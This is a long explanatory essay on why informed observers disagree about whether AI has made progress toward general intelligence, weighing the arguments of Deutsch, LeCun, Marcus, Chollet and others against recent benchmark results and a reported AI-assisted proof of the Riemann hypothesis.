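# Has there been any progress toward general intelligence? Why informed observers disagree

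## What is being claimed when someone says there has been no progress?

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with the company's AI system, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, took the proof as a sign of machines far beyond human ability. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997, a special-purpose feat that did not carry over to much else.

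Both sides accept that something remarkable happened, but they disagree about whether it counts as progress toward general intelligence. General intelligence is the capacity to learn and do a very wide range of mental tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Someone who has never seen a tax form or a chessboard can learn to handle both. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not have filled in a tax form, which is why researchers call such systems narrow. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with general intelligence, and people usually define the level required by comparison with a human. Benjamin Larsen described AGI, in a conversation published by the World Economic Forum, as a system that can understand, learn and apply knowledge across a range of tasks comparable to a person's.

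Most of the current argument is about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a program whose many simple connected units adjust to examples during training. Developers first train it to predict text, then usually train it further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Anthropic's Claude is an LLM, and so are the main AI products of OpenAI and Google.

### Target, distance and route

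To claim progress toward general intelligence, one needs a definition of the goal, a way to measure how far away it is, and a view on whether the current approach can reach it. People who claim or deny progress seldom spell out all three.

Observers disagree about what counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, defines it mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work, across many domains, at least as well as people. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defined it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all", up to the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). A machine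 that did most paid work competently and never had an original idea would meet RAND's definition but not Hassabis's. Hassabis also said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than tackling an existing one. By that standard, the Riemann proof is impressive but incomplete evidence, because a human supplied the conjecture.

Even when people agree on a target, they can't measure progress toward it until someone operationalizes it, which means setting a rule that turns a vague concept into something measurable. In AI research, this is usually done with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 476*, described a recent benchmark called Humanity's Sixth Sense, which the companies Elorian and Scale AI built to measure visual common sense. It has 522 questions about 288 images and 234 video clips. One question is whether more books would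 fit in a bookcase, and another is whether the chains on horses pulling a plough bear the weight of the drag. People got 93.1% right on the first try, while the best AI system in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%.

The 39.5-point gap is a distance of some kind, but it is much less clear that it is the distance to general intelligence. That depends on how well 522 questions about pictures represent general intelligence. Even if they represented it perfectly, the scale would be uncertain, because the last ten points might take more work than the first fifty, or less. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledges the shortfall but is more struck by how well LLMs now do at tasks that many people assumed would need a quite different sort of AI. The same score of 53.6 can be read as a measure of what is missing or of what has unexpectedly been achieved.

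A comparison of two lists makes the difficulty with distance plainer. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names six problems that stand between present systems and AGI:

- hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones),
- continual learning,
- learning from video,
- data efficiency,
- generalization,
- reliability.

Hassabis's own list of gaps in January overlaps heavily with the forum post's. It included planning, continual learning, learning from only a few examples, and better long-term memory and reasoning. Yet the forum post concludes that LLMs have made no progress on any of its six problems, while Hassabis thought that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". Judging from the lists, they seem to differ mainly in what they count as progress. Someone who counts only solutions to these problems will see no progress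 until one is solved, while someone who also counts the work already done on other problems may conclude that most of the work needed for AGI is complete.

### Two kinds of progress

The route raises a different problem. Suppose a company sets out to build a universal interpreter, a machine that can join any group of people and learn their language by listening. It starts by selling an electronic phrasebook. The first edition holds 2,000 sentences in ten languages, and the second holds two million in 300. On a test of everyday sentences, the share translated correctly rises from 20% to 90%. The second edition is far better for travellers, but it still learns nothing by listening. If the interpreter will use nothing from the phrasebook, the engineers have as much work left as when they began.

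A researcher works out how a machine could infer a grammar from a few hours of speech. The prototype can handle a made-up language of fifty words but scores zero on the test. Less work remains, even though the measured ability has not improved.

The phrasebook is an example of progress in ability, meaning that systems can do more of what a general intelligence can do. The researcher's idea is an example of progress along a route, in which less work remains before anyone builds general intelligence because what exists now will be part of it or lead to it. People use "progress" for both, and much of the disagreement about AI comes from some people asserting one kind while others deny the other.

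*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026), an independent monograph, makes almost exactly this distinction. Kriuk requires any bridge from narrow to general intelligence to cover many tasks, adapt to new ones without human retuning, and change its own structure to suit the problem. Kriuk argues that making models larger has brought enormous gains on the first requirement, partial gains on the second and almost none on the third, and so has produced "a very long pier" rather than a bridge. This conclusion depends heavily on the third requirement. Kriuk complains that a large model does not turn itself into a simpler kind of program when one would do, but it is not obvious that general intelligence has to do this.

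Ability can even rise while general intelligence gets further away. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, an organization that runs AI benchmarks, said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI "by five to 10 years" because the industry had become absorbed in LLMs (reprinted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). The figure is a guess, since nobody can observe the research that would otherwise have taken place. But the claim is coherent, because the success of LLMs could draw researchers away from work that would lead to AGI sooner.

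The phrase "or lead to it" makes the definition broad. The phrasebook's two million sentences might turn out to be just what the researcher needs to test the theory of grammar, in which case the phrasebook shortened the route even though no part of it ends up inside the interpreter. LLMs could help in a similar way. After the Riemann proof, Lichtenberg reports, Wang predicted that the models will become clever enough to take over all of AI research. If that is right, LLMs could lead to AGI by helping to discover a successor that shares nothing with their design. Anyone who says that LLMs do not lead to AGI has to reject this possibility as well as the simpler one, that AGI will be a bigger LLM.

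An older exchange shows how easily people talk past each other on this question. The physicist David Deutsch wrote in a 2012 essay, available on the Oxford Martin School's website, that the field of AGI "has made no progress whatever" in six decades. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* disagreed, calling probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain facts bear on one another, a very important advance. These models certainly expanded what programs could do. But they count against Deutsch's claim only if AGI, when someone builds it, draws on them, and the commenter did not address whether it will.

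### Why this is not a dispute about dates

Whether there has been progress toward AGI is a separate question from when it will arrive, though arguments about the first often turn into arguments about the second. A forecast depends on how much work remains and how fast people (or machines) will do it, and neither has to follow from how much they have already done. A person could believe that seventy years of AI research have contributed nothing and still expect AGI within five years, because they think a single idea is missing and somebody might have it tomorrow.

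Deutsch does not say when AGI will arrive. In the essay where he denies all progress, he also argues that the laws of physics imply AGI must be possible, and that people who think it impossible and people who think it imminent are both mistaken. The forum post with the six problems gives no year either, on the grounds that progress in basic science is hard to predict. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, is a milder case. In 2023 he wrote a paper contrasting AGI with generative AI, which includes LLMs. When he discussed the paper on The Jim Rutt Show, he put the odds of AGI within five years at "maybe 60-40" (*Transcript of EP 211*, 2023).

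Discoveries sometimes arrive without visible progress toward them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were still projecting a proof in the 2040s as late as July 2026, and around 2035 just before the announcement. Mowshowitz adds that many of them do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. It was still far from 2026, even though the target was precisely defined.

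Someone can just as consistently believe that progress has been great and that general intelligence is still far off. Sarma and colleagues report a large 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task. The median answer was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. That shift is hard to explain unless the respondents thought they had just seen a lot of progress, yet the median was still 24 years away. For the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, the median was 2116. These figures are old by the field's standards, and Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates from prediction markets and from models based on computing power in the 2030s. The more lasting lesson is that changing the target alone moved the survey's median answer by 69 years.

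Different definitions don't fully explain the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains even when people share both a definition and the evidence. Researchers with similar training, in the same organizations, looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

### Four views

Most positions fall into four groups. The no-progress view holds that past advances in AI, however useful, are not steps toward general intelligence. The dead-end view holds that current methods improve real abilities but cannot be extended to general intelligence. The gradual-progress view holds that AI has covered a measurable part of the distance to general intelligence and has a measurable part left. The arrival view holds that existing systems have general intelligence by reasonable standards.

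Deutsch's flat denial predates LLMs. More recently, The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports Deutsch as saying that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations, and only secondarily about turning them into actions, as a system turns prompts into output. Yann LeCun is the best-known proponent of the dead-end view. He won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta to found AMI Labs, which pursues a different approach. In *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*, Imperatrice (2026) reports that LeCun responded to the excitement over the Riemann proof by saying that an AI that still cannot drive is an odd sort of superintelligence.

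| View | A holder | What the holder says of today's systems |
|---|---|---|
| No-progress | David Deutsch, physicist | Turning prompts into output is not what makes people general intelligences; choosing their own motivations is (The Decoder) |
| Dead-end | Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | They pass exams and write code but cannot deal with the physical world, and training on text will never get them to human level (Kahn) |
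| Gradual-progress | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Impressive, but "nowhere near" AGI as of January 2026, and perhaps one or two breakthroughs short of it (Kahn) |
| Arrival | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | They are already beginning to slip past human-level AGI toward superintelligence (Kahn) |

Three of these four people lead or founded companies whose plans depend on the view listed beside their name, so their standing in the field is a poor guide to who is right.

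These positions are less distinct than a table suggests. Kahn puts Hassabis and LeCun on the same side because both said in Davos that LLMs in their current form will not reach human-level intelligence. But they disagree about how to get there. LeCun wants a completely different approach, built on models that learn from video to predict what will happen next, while Hassabis speaks of adding one or two breakthroughs. McDowell (2026) reports that in June 2026 Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that DeepMind's founding plan, whose first step was to "solve intelligence", had broadly gone "unbelievably well". That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the work so far does not lead toward general intelligence.

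LeCun and Deutsch are also easy to confuse, since neither expects AGI to grow out of present systems. But LeCun grants that these systems have real abilities and says which abilities they lack, so a machine that learned to act sensibly in the physical world would count as an advance. Deutsch thinks a longer list of accomplished tasks is the wrong kind of evidence. He did accept one test, which Altman proposed. A future model would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it reached the answer.

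## Why do some hold that better performance is not progress at all?

David Deutsch discounts accomplished tasks because of an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper that nobody derives theories from data. In Popper's account, people notice a problem, guess at an explanation, and then look for errors in the guess. Deutsch thinks that general intelligence is this ability to create new explanations, and that no program yet written has any of it.

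### From explanations to "no progress whatever"

Deutsch made the argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and in *Creative blocks* (2012), an essay for the magazine Aeon. It starts from the premise that the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer, given enough time and memory, to emulate anything a physical object does. A brain is a physical object, so some program must have human abilities, and the only obstacle is that nobody knows how to write it.

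Programmers usually decide which outputs should follow from which inputs, then find a way to produce them. This method works for tasks like converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, but Deutsch thinks it cannot yield a program that creates explanations. Suppose a programmer lists acceptable explanations of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motions of galaxies, and the program prints one. The program hasn't created that explanation, because whoever wrote the list had already thought of it. Deutsch concludes in *Creative blocks* that the human ability to create explanations is "qualitatively different from all other functionalities". In his view, a program either has this ability or lacks it, and getting better at other things brings it no closer.

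Deutsch uses apes as his example of minds without the ability. In the abridged essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which pick up useful behaviour from one another without understanding its purpose. Since people have the ability and apes lack it, he reasons, the recipe for it must lie in the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. He therefore finds it plausible that a single idea is missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever.

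The book adds that no test of behaviour can detect the ability. *AGI and the beginning of infinity*, a newsletter essay, summarizes the book's point that an observer cannot tell how much of the knowledge in an output came from the input and how much the program created. A chatbot that tells a good joke may be repeating its programmer's joke. The same problem affects the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) denies that a program gets closer to being a person by keeping the judge unsure for longer.

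Deutsch also makes a stronger claim in that essay, that AI research has been moving away from general intelligence. He argues that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 came from confining the search more narrowly to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A general intelligence could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide halfway through to play the most interesting move, or invent another game. The chess program plays well because its designers have ruled out those possibilities. Deutsch concludes that researchers will have to stop setting testable objectives and training programs to meet them.

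This description suits chess programs better than LLMs. LLMs are also trained on a narrow objective, predicting text, but they develop a wide range of abilities. They can translate, write code and discuss chess, even though they don't play chess very well.

### What Deutsch says about LLMs

Deutsch has warmed to LLMs as tools, but he still doesn't see them as progress toward general intelligence. In late 2023 Joseph Walker hosted a conversation between Deutsch and the psychologist Steven Pinker, *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch did not want anyone to take ChatGPT away, but he did not think it was creative. Pinker thought it was "pretty creative" and mentioned a poem about electrons that Deutsch had reproduced online. Deutsch replied that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before.

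In Sana's podcast episode *The beginning of infinity*, from September 2025, Deutsch estimated that LLMs had perhaps doubled the speed of his writing. He said they were going in "a great direction", but one almost opposite to the direction of AGI. In The Spectator Australia's *David Deutsch*, published that December, he said that the field was nowhere near AGI and that LLMs were not the way to get there. He acknowledged that they can seem human, but said that people also see human thoughts in their pets.

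When the podcast hosts asked what a sign of AGI would look like, Deutsch said it would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, rather than anything in a machine. The theory would explain why any program with the stated property would be an AGI. In the universal interpreter example, he is waiting for the researcher's idea about grammar and doesn't care how many sentences the phrasebook holds. Yet he also accepted Altman's hypothetical GPT-8 as convincing, so behaviour can be some evidence if it includes a good account of how the answer came about.

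### Is the ability all or nothing?

People differ enormously in what they can explain, which is a difficulty for a theory that treats the ability to explain as all or nothing. Somewhere between 21% and 24% of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people may be unable to total a bank deposit slip. In *David Deutsch*, an interview from January 2022, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether these people could have created the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch said that brain defects might account for a few of them but not for a quarter of the population. He said the others lack certain knowledge and have not wanted it enough to go through the process of getting it, much as an English speaker might like to know Mandarin but never learn it.

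Patel then brought up identical twins who grew up in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified feature of the children might lead adults to treat them alike. This is a weak answer because he is defending his theory with a cause nobody has found, but he doesn't really need it. If genes affect how quickly people think or how much they can hold in mind, IQ could be highly heritable even if everyone had the same basic ability. Similarly, an old computer can run the same programs as a new one, even if it takes a thousand times longer and needs extra memory.

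Animals are harder to fit into this view. Patel described a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle to open the door, although it has never seen another cat do so. The cat seems to have made a guess and tested it. Deutsch attributed the behavior to the cat's genes. He argued that a wolf chasing a rabbit also runs through a pattern of trees that no wolf has met before, and that another wolf would do the same thing in the same circumstances. He may be right, but he could say this about any clever thing an animal did, so it is hard to think of an observation that would reveal a partial ability to someone who reasons this way.

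In Deutsch's account of prehistory, early humans could already create explanations but went hundreds of thousands of years with almost no innovation because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If that is right, performance can be a terrible guide to the underlying ability, which is what he says about AI. It would also mean that the all-or-nothing premise rests mostly on his theory of knowledge and very little on what people and animals do.

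Even if general intelligence is all-or-nothing, there could still have been progress toward it. An aircraft either leaves the ground or stays on it, but lighter engines and better wings were progress toward flight before any aircraft flew. The argument from genes has the same gap. Suppose human intelligence needs four components and chimpanzees have three of them. The fourth might take up very little DNA and be useless without the rest, in which case an engineer who had built the first three would have done most of the work. Deutsch's own book describes a "jump to universality", in which a gradually improving system becomes able to do everything in some domain. So to show that there has been no progress, he also has to show that AI has been improving in the wrong respects.

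### Goertzel's reply

Ben Goertzel answered Deutsch in a 2012 article, *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet*. He agreed that AGI was possible and that nobody had built one, but he blamed weak computers, too little funding, and researchers' failure to work out how to make the parts of a mind work together, rather than bad philosophy. In his view, the brain combines many mechanisms that evolution adapted closely to one another, and general intelligence emerges only from the whole. A team could therefore have most of the right parts and still have a machine that performed badly.

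This explains how there could be a lot of progress with few visible results. But without a theory of general intelligence as a whole, nobody can be sure that what they have built is part of it. A researcher whose system disappoints can always say that the integration isn't finished, so Deutsch could fairly ask how Goertzel would find out that a component was the wrong one.

Events since 2012 have partly tested the rest of the reply. Computing power and funding grew enormously, and the main result was LLMs, which are far more capable than anything Goertzel or Deutsch could point to in 2012. Shortages of both had therefore limited what AI could do. But Goertzel still distinguished LLMs from AGI in a 2023 paper, which suggests that relieving those shortages did not remove the obstacle he and Deutsch were arguing about.

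### The first-step fallacy

An older argument for a similar conclusion does not depend on AGI being possible. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, called the belief that an early success puts a project on a continuous path to complete success the "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the argument, remarking that someone who climbs a hill has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. In a more famous comparison, his brother Stuart likened the belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

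A monkey climbing a tree does get nearer to the moon, and measurements would show steady progress until it reached the top. The comparison shows that early success is a bad reason to expect final success, but it cannot show that a particular method is a dead end. The first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose about 12 metres, lower than many trees, and rockets did eventually reach the moon. To tell whether a method is a dead end, one has to know what will stop it from going further.

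Hubert Dreyfus argued that symbolic AI would stall because it represents knowledge as symbols and thinking as rules for manipulating them. People rely largely on skill and on a sense of what matters in a situation, he thought, and nobody can write that down as a complete set of rules. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, he saw symbolic AI as the latest version of rationalism, a philosophical programme that Martin Heidegger and others had already discredited. He made his case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for RAND, and in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). A reviewer of the book in The New York Review of Books agreed that small early successes had made researchers overconfident, and noted how many examples of this Dreyfus had collected.

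Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI, and earlier than most of the field. Decades of attempts to give computers common sense by writing it down as rules produced nothing like general intelligence. His claims about particular tasks have held up poorly. In 1965 he wrote that no program could play even amateur chess. This described the programs of the time more than it predicted future ones, but two years later he lost to a program called Mac Hack. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the AI researcher Seymour Papert (1968) mocked him for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert was hostile to Dreyfus and may not have reported the claim fairly. If Dreyfus did make it, he was wrong, because in 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 table tennis matches against people.

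In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus advised that people and computers work as partners, with the computer processing discrete symbols in well-structured problems. The idea of a partnership looks good now, but he gave the computer much too small a share of the work.

LLMs complicate the score, because they don't come from the tradition that Dreyfus attacked. Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two early schools of AI, one that used logic and treated minds as symbol systems, and another that used statistics and modelled itself on the brain. The brothers had more sympathy for the second school, to which neural networks belong. They still doubted that a network would generalize as people do unless it had human-like needs and a human-like body. LLMs have neither, and they handle everyday language and a good deal of common sense. Some of what Dreyfus thought nobody could write down as rules turned out to be learnable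 from what people had written down for other reasons. (How much is another matter, given how far the best system trails people on whether more books will fit in a bookcase.)

For decades a critic could also have said that neural networks could improve without ever leading to general intelligence, and their results would have done little to refute this. The warning against extrapolating was sound then too, but it was not a reason to expect neural networks to fail.

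### Do new proofs refute the argument?

When a program helps to prove a theorem that nobody knew how to prove, its makers cannot have supplied all the knowledge. Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, but *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof also weakens the dark matter example, because software can check a proof without containing one. A programmer can therefore specify what would count as success without already knowing the answer.

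*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by one of Deutsch's followers, restates the theory and adds that LLMs only "remix what exists in their training corpus". This position is very vulnerable to objection, because if remixing can settle the Riemann hypothesis, it can do much more than the word suggests.

Deutsch's view is easier to defend. The calculator comparison doesn't help much, because a calculator follows a known procedure and nobody had a procedure for this. A distinction he drew on the Sana podcast helps more. He said that mental arithmetic has a well-defined objective, but most of life is more like gardening, where people revise their idea of the garden as they work on it. Proving a stated theorem also has a well-defined objective. In the earlier interview with Patel, he accepted that a program might work out winning moves for itself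 in chess, but denied that it could do the same in an economy, where most value comes from new ideas such as the smartphone. The sociologist Harry Collins draws a similar boundary in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*. He accepts that computers can discover things in closed spaces, even things that people never could, but thinks that science also involves agreeing on what counts as data.

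Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, recalls a fellow researcher's objection that no AI has independently posed a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. Whether or not that charge is fair to the researcher, it isn't fair to Deutsch, who had already written in 2019 that objectives are ideas like any others and that a thinker creates and improves them during the search.

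But the distinction doesn't fully resolve the difficulty for Deutsch. He told Pinker that a machine confined to a predetermined range of ideas will eventually get stuck, even on a task someone else has set, because nobody can foresee which ideas the task will need. A machine built in 1900 to find new ways of generating electricity would never have invented nuclear power if it couldn't think about uranium. By that reasoning, a system with no creativity should have got stuck on the Riemann hypothesis. Either Claude has some creativity, or Alpöge supplied all the creativity the proof needed, or very hard problems need less of it than Deutsch supposed.

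Deutsch's strongest answer is that general intelligences create explanations, as he has said all along, and a proof can establish that a theorem is true without explaining why. McBurnett notes that no human has read through the 17 million lines of this proof, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go as far as redefining a proof as something that gives people insight, which this one so far has not. Deutsch's answer doesn't depend on that definition. It may not last, however, because mathematicians often replace a first proof with one that makes the reasons clear. If an AI system finds that version too, Deutsch will need another reply.

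Deutsch could still argue that a theory is needed, since the proof doesn't show how to write an AGI. But it isn't obvious that building one requires a theory. Evolution produced general intelligence without one. Deutsch considers whether researchers could evolve AGIs from ape-like programs. He objects that the experiment would cause vast suffering, but doesn't say that it would fail.

Deutsch's explanation of how people became creative makes this harder to dismiss. He thinks creativity evolved because it helped our ancestors copy one another's complicated behaviour, which they couldn't do without guessing what the behaviour was for. LLMs also learn by imitating people, and if pressure to imitate produced creativity once, it might do so again. The best reply is probably that our ancestors had only a few examples to learn from, so they had to understand them, while an LLM has so many that it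 can manage without understanding. On the Sana podcast, Deutsch agreed that a learner who grasps an explanation can manage with few examples. Researchers can measure how well machines learn from few examples.

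## Can AI keep improving by methods that never lead to general intelligence?

Yann LeCun's favourite comparison is between self-driving cars and teenage drivers. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that no company has built a car that can drive itself anywhere, while any teenager can learn to drive in a few hours, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). But the teenager has also spent about sixteen years watching things move. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. His main complaint is therefore that LLMs learn from the wrong material, rather than that they need too many examples. On this view, LLMs can keep getting better at what text teaches without ever learning what it leaves out.

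### Predicting text and predicting the world

An LLM handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. This is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's connections slightly to reduce the penalty, over trillions of tokens.

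A model can learn a surprising amount from this objective, because it is easier to predict the next line of a worked sum if you can add. LeCun accepts that the objective suits mathematics and programming, where sequences are fairly predictable, but he thinks most information about the physical world is much harder to predict.

A model can give a probability to every possible next token, but not to every possible next frame of a video. Even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2^10,000 possible versions. Most of the differences between possible frames don't matter, such as exactly how each leaf on a tree moves. A model that has to make one best guess for every pixel tends to average the possibilities and produce a blur. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), condenses its input into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary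 instead of the next frame. Ideally, the summary includes an approaching car but omits how the leaves move.

LeCun wants such predictions mainly for planning. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes an April 2026 lecture in which he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the next state, written *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*). A planner applies *f* repeatedly to an imagined series of actions, compares the predicted result with the goal, and tries other series until it finds a good one. For example, someone who wants the papers under a full cup of coffee can predict that yanking them out would spill it, and reject that plan without trying it. LeCun said that almost none of today's AI agents, systems that act for a user, can predict what their actions will do.

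Part of that claim was soon outdated. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, describes how Astra played small turn-based games that came without instructions. It worked out the mechanics, wrote them down as logical rules, and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning its moves. Those rules are a world model in LeCun's sense, and an LLM built them. But a game with exact states and separate turns is much closer to programming than to driving. The result shows that LLMs can plan by predicting consequences, but it is little evidence either way about the coffee example.

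LeCun's own approach, JEPA, hasn't produced a machine that can make coffee either. His case that LLMs lack something is considerably stronger than his case that JEPA will supply it. His company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from his circle in May supported JEPA but showed that current models still break easily when conditions change. LeCun told the audience at Brown that within five years people might, at best, be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence.

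### Marcus's even numbers

Gary Marcus has a different objection, which predates LLMs and also applies to purely abstract tasks. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he trained a small neural network to return whatever binary number it received. The training examples were all even, so they ended in 0. When Marcus tested the network on odd numbers, it still put 0 at the end. A person who saw the same examples would probably guess that the output always matches the input. The network had learned each digit separately and had never seen an example in which the last digit was 1.

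Marcus concluded that such networks generalize well to cases like those in their training data and badly to cases outside it. He thinks a mind also needs symbols, including rules with variables like "for any *x*, return *x*".

If he is right, AI can easily keep improving without becoming general. Whenever a system fails on the odd numbers, its developers can add odd numbers to the training data. The system can then handle them, but it is no better prepared for the next kind of case that nobody thought to include. Adding data also makes the argument hard to test, because once the training data includes much of the internet, few people can say with confidence what lies outside it.

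One attempt to test this uses unfamiliar games. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) describes the system as a genuine advance, according to multiple reports. Marcus found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic world models, but said the key question was how robust this ability is. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

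I think Astra's success only partly vindicates Marcus. It supports his claim that symbols matter. But if a neural network learned to write its own symbolic rules, then training neural networks was a way of getting what he wanted, and the dead-end view is somewhat weaker. Marcus also notes that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so OpenAI's engineers may have added more symbolic machinery than the results show.

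### Have the missing parts moved?

The Effective Altruism Forum post makes the dead-end view more specific by listing six unsolved problems. One is generalization, the problem Marcus raises. The evidence on the other five is uneven.

**Continual learning** is learning that continues after training ends, as it does in people. An LLM's connections normally stay fixed once its developer releases it, so it retains what it picks up during a conversation only while that material remains available to it. One way around this is test-time fine-tuning, in which the system adjusts its connections using the few examples in a new puzzle before answering. François Chollet described this method on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 as an attempt to remove one of the main limitations of LLMs. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, attributes some of the latest gains on ARC Prize's puzzles to this kind of adaptation.

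Keeping more of a model's earlier work also helps. Astra scored 62.7% on the games when the harness, the software around the model, carried forward only the notes Astra saved. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning. So there are now good substitutes for continual learning within a task. But these don't match the learning of a new employee, whose approach to the job gradually changes over a year through thousands of small lessons.

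**Data efficiency** has improved greatly in one sense. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the game levels, so it can learn an unfamiliar task from very little experience. But it had first trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Whether this counts against it depends on the comparison, since human players also start with years of experience and a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution. The result should impress someone who wants a machine that learns a new job quickly more than someone who wants one that can be trained on as little information as a child receives.

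The Riemann proof is probably the best recent evidence of progress on **hierarchical planning**, because completing a 17-million-line proof requires dividing the work into a great many smaller results. Claude had Alpöge's guidance, so it didn't have to do all the planning, and proof-checking software could catch mistakes at every step, which no such software can do for a robot clearing up a kitchen. Still, the claim that LLMs have made no progress on this problem is no longer credible.

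**Reliability** matters more as tasks get longer. If every step has to go right, a system that gets each one right 99% of the time finishes a hundred steps without an error only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 92% to 51% with Astra. This rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a false answer instead of declining to answer. I would call this real but uneven progress, because Astra also got worse at some other things, including banking support tasks and reasoning over long documents.

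**Learning from video** appears to have progressed least. Astra trailed people by almost 40 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test of visual common sense. The test measures understanding and doesn't show how a system acquired it, but a system that had learned about the world by watching it ought to do better. Of the five problems, LeCun cares about this one most, so his version of the dead-end view has held up better over the past two years than the forum post's.

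### Chollet's off-ramp

Chollet stated the dead-end view directly in his 2024 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had been telling people for years that scaling up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, would keep producing better results but would not lead to AGI.

His reason was that a trained network is a very complicated curve that passes through or near its training examples. It can fill in the gaps between them, which he called local generalization, but it does badly far from them. With enough examples it can automate almost anything that stays the same, but in his account people need intelligence to deal with change.

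Chollet preferred program search, in which a system combines simple operations until it finds a program that reproduces the examples. This can work from one or two examples, but the number of possible programs grows exponentially with program length. With 100 operations, there are 10^20 possible ten-step sequences. He proposed using deep learning to suggest which programs to try, much as a mathematician has an intuition about which proof will work.

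In the same conversation, he called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI and claimed that OpenAI had set AGI back by five to ten years. He blamed OpenAI for the industry's preoccupation with LLMs and for leading the top laboratories to stop publishing their research. He recalled that around 2015 perhaps a thousandth as many people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions.

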